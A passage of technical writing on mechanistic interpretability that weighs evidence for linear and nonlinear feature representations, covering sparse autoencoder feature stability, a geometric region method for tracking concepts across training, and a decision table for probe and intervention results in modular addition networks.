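In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tried to make the linear representation hypothesis falsifiable. They assume that features are atomic, meaning that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary of M, each scaled by a positive strength, and that the strengths can be recovered from the activation.

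They prove that the dictionary is essentially unique if the inputs cover every combination of K features with enough variety. No other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K directions per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K of them for some inputs. They compare using another dictionary to inventing the word "sidewalktree" because sidewalks and trees usually appear together. The word shortens descriptions of scenes with both, but not of a tree without a sidewalk.

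The theory predicts that as autoencoders grow, they find the most common atomic features first and then keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text embedding models, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features found at size 4,096 had a match in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while the overlap for principal components was usually zero and never above 15%. Broad features that split into narrower ones as the autoencoder grew sometimes came back at the largest sizes, as the theory also predicts.

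Finding the same features twice is better evidence for linear structure than good reconstruction is, because a flexible method could reconstruct the activations without finding the same features each time. But stable features could exist alongside nonlinear ones, and this test cannot measure how much the autoencoders miss.

The uniqueness theorem also doesn't apply to modular addition. When K is at least 2, it requires infinitely many different combinations of strengths, but the addition table has only 12,769 inputs. A dictionary with one direction per input would describe every activation exactly while using only one direction at a time. Such a dictionary is a lookup table, so sparsity alone can't support the claim that everything is linear. The total number of features has to be small too. In addition, a point that can lie anywhere on a circle has no natural set of positive directions,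 so different autoencoders could divide the circle differently.

### Tracking a feature's geometry during training

A feature might also change form during training, so it helps to compare saved copies of the network from different stages. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) describes the region that a concept occupies by its axis, span and norm band. The axis is the average direction of the activations that have the concept, after scaling each to length 1. The span is the largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between any of these activations and the axis. The norm band runs from the length of the shortest activation to that of the longest. The researcher can then measure how far the axis has turned between two stages of training, whether the span has widened, and whether the norm band has moved.

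They fitted each region to 50 examples and tested it on 50 others. On average, the region contained 94% of the new examples, but it often contained inputs without the concept too. For most kinds of visual concept, between 50% and 55% of the inputs inside the region had the concept, where 50% means that the region doesn't distinguish inputs with the concept from those without it. For groups of related words in a small language model, the figure was 79%.

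The method would detect some nonlinear forms and miss others. If a property is present at x = −3 and 3 but absent at −1 and 1, the average direction is zero, so there is no meaningful axis, but the norm band still separates the two groups. With XOR on the corners of a square centred at zero, the average direction is also zero and all four points have the same length, so neither measure helps. Measuring the probe gap at each stage tests more directly whether a feature has changed from linear to nonlinear form. The axis and norm band could then help describe the change.

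### Deciding between the outcomes

Once the researcher has run the deletions and probes, each candidate feature in the remaining activation falls into one of four groups.

| Outcome | Probes on held-out pairs | Effect of intervening | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and used | a linear probe succeeds | swapping the feature along a few directions changes the answer as predicted | few such features account for most of the remaining activation's effect |
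| Nonlinear and used | linear probes fail and a nonlinear probe succeeds | linear swaps fail, but swaps through a simple nonlinear map work | the map works on values it wasn't fitted to and fails on an untrained network; no relabelling makes the feature linear |
| Readable but unused | some probe succeeds | swapping or deleting the feature doesn't change the answer | the same result when the researcher also deletes possible backups |
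| Unexplained | no probe tried succeeds | exchanging the whole remaining activation changes the answer | the size of the effect, compared with random changes of equal size |

If exchanging the remaining activation has no effect and no probe succeeds, there is nothing left to explain.

The requirement about relabelling matters most for the second row. Suppose the network has a Clock and also keeps a Pizza's midpoints in the remaining activation. The midpoints are linear features, and swapping their coordinates would change the answer as expected for a Pizza, so they belong in the first row. They could be mistaken for a nonlinear feature because, on the remaining activation, linear probes for the answer's point would fail and quadratic probes would largely succeed.

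The fourth row is an acceptable result, and most of the nonlinear error in language models currently belongs there. It would be a mistake to call such a remainder nonlinear just because linear probes failed, or linear because it is small.

The probe loss may have caused a nonlinear feature in the second row. Training could have pushed that feature into a curved form to make room for the Clock's variables in the directions that the probes read. The researcher can check this by training a second network from the same starting weights with λ = 0 and repeating the test.

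| Feature in the network trained with λ = 0 | Feature in the network trained with the probe loss | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| nonlinear | nonlinear | the probe loss didn't cause the nonlinear form |
| linear | nonlinear | the probe loss moved the feature |
| absent | nonlinear | the probe loss created the feature, perhaps as a step towards the Clock's variables |
| linear | absent | the network no longer needs the feature |

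The comparison should use the full activation h as well as r. If the second network has learned a Pizza, the Clock's variables will explain little of its activation before the hidden layer, so its r will contain much more than the first network's. The two networks can also learn different frequencies, so the researcher needs several pairs of networks and the same control targets as for the probe loss.

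Only ten of the 128 dimensions are taken up, so a feature seems unlikely to become nonlinear for lack of space. It would be more likely to do so if the researcher penalised linear readability instead of rewarding it. *LEACE* suggests building linear erasure into training so that a network can't use a chosen concept, but leaves open whether gradient descent would store the concept in a completely nonlinear form instead. A modular addition network would be a good place to test this, because the researcher could erase the ten Clock coordinates throughout training and then look for the same ten numbers with nonlinear probes.
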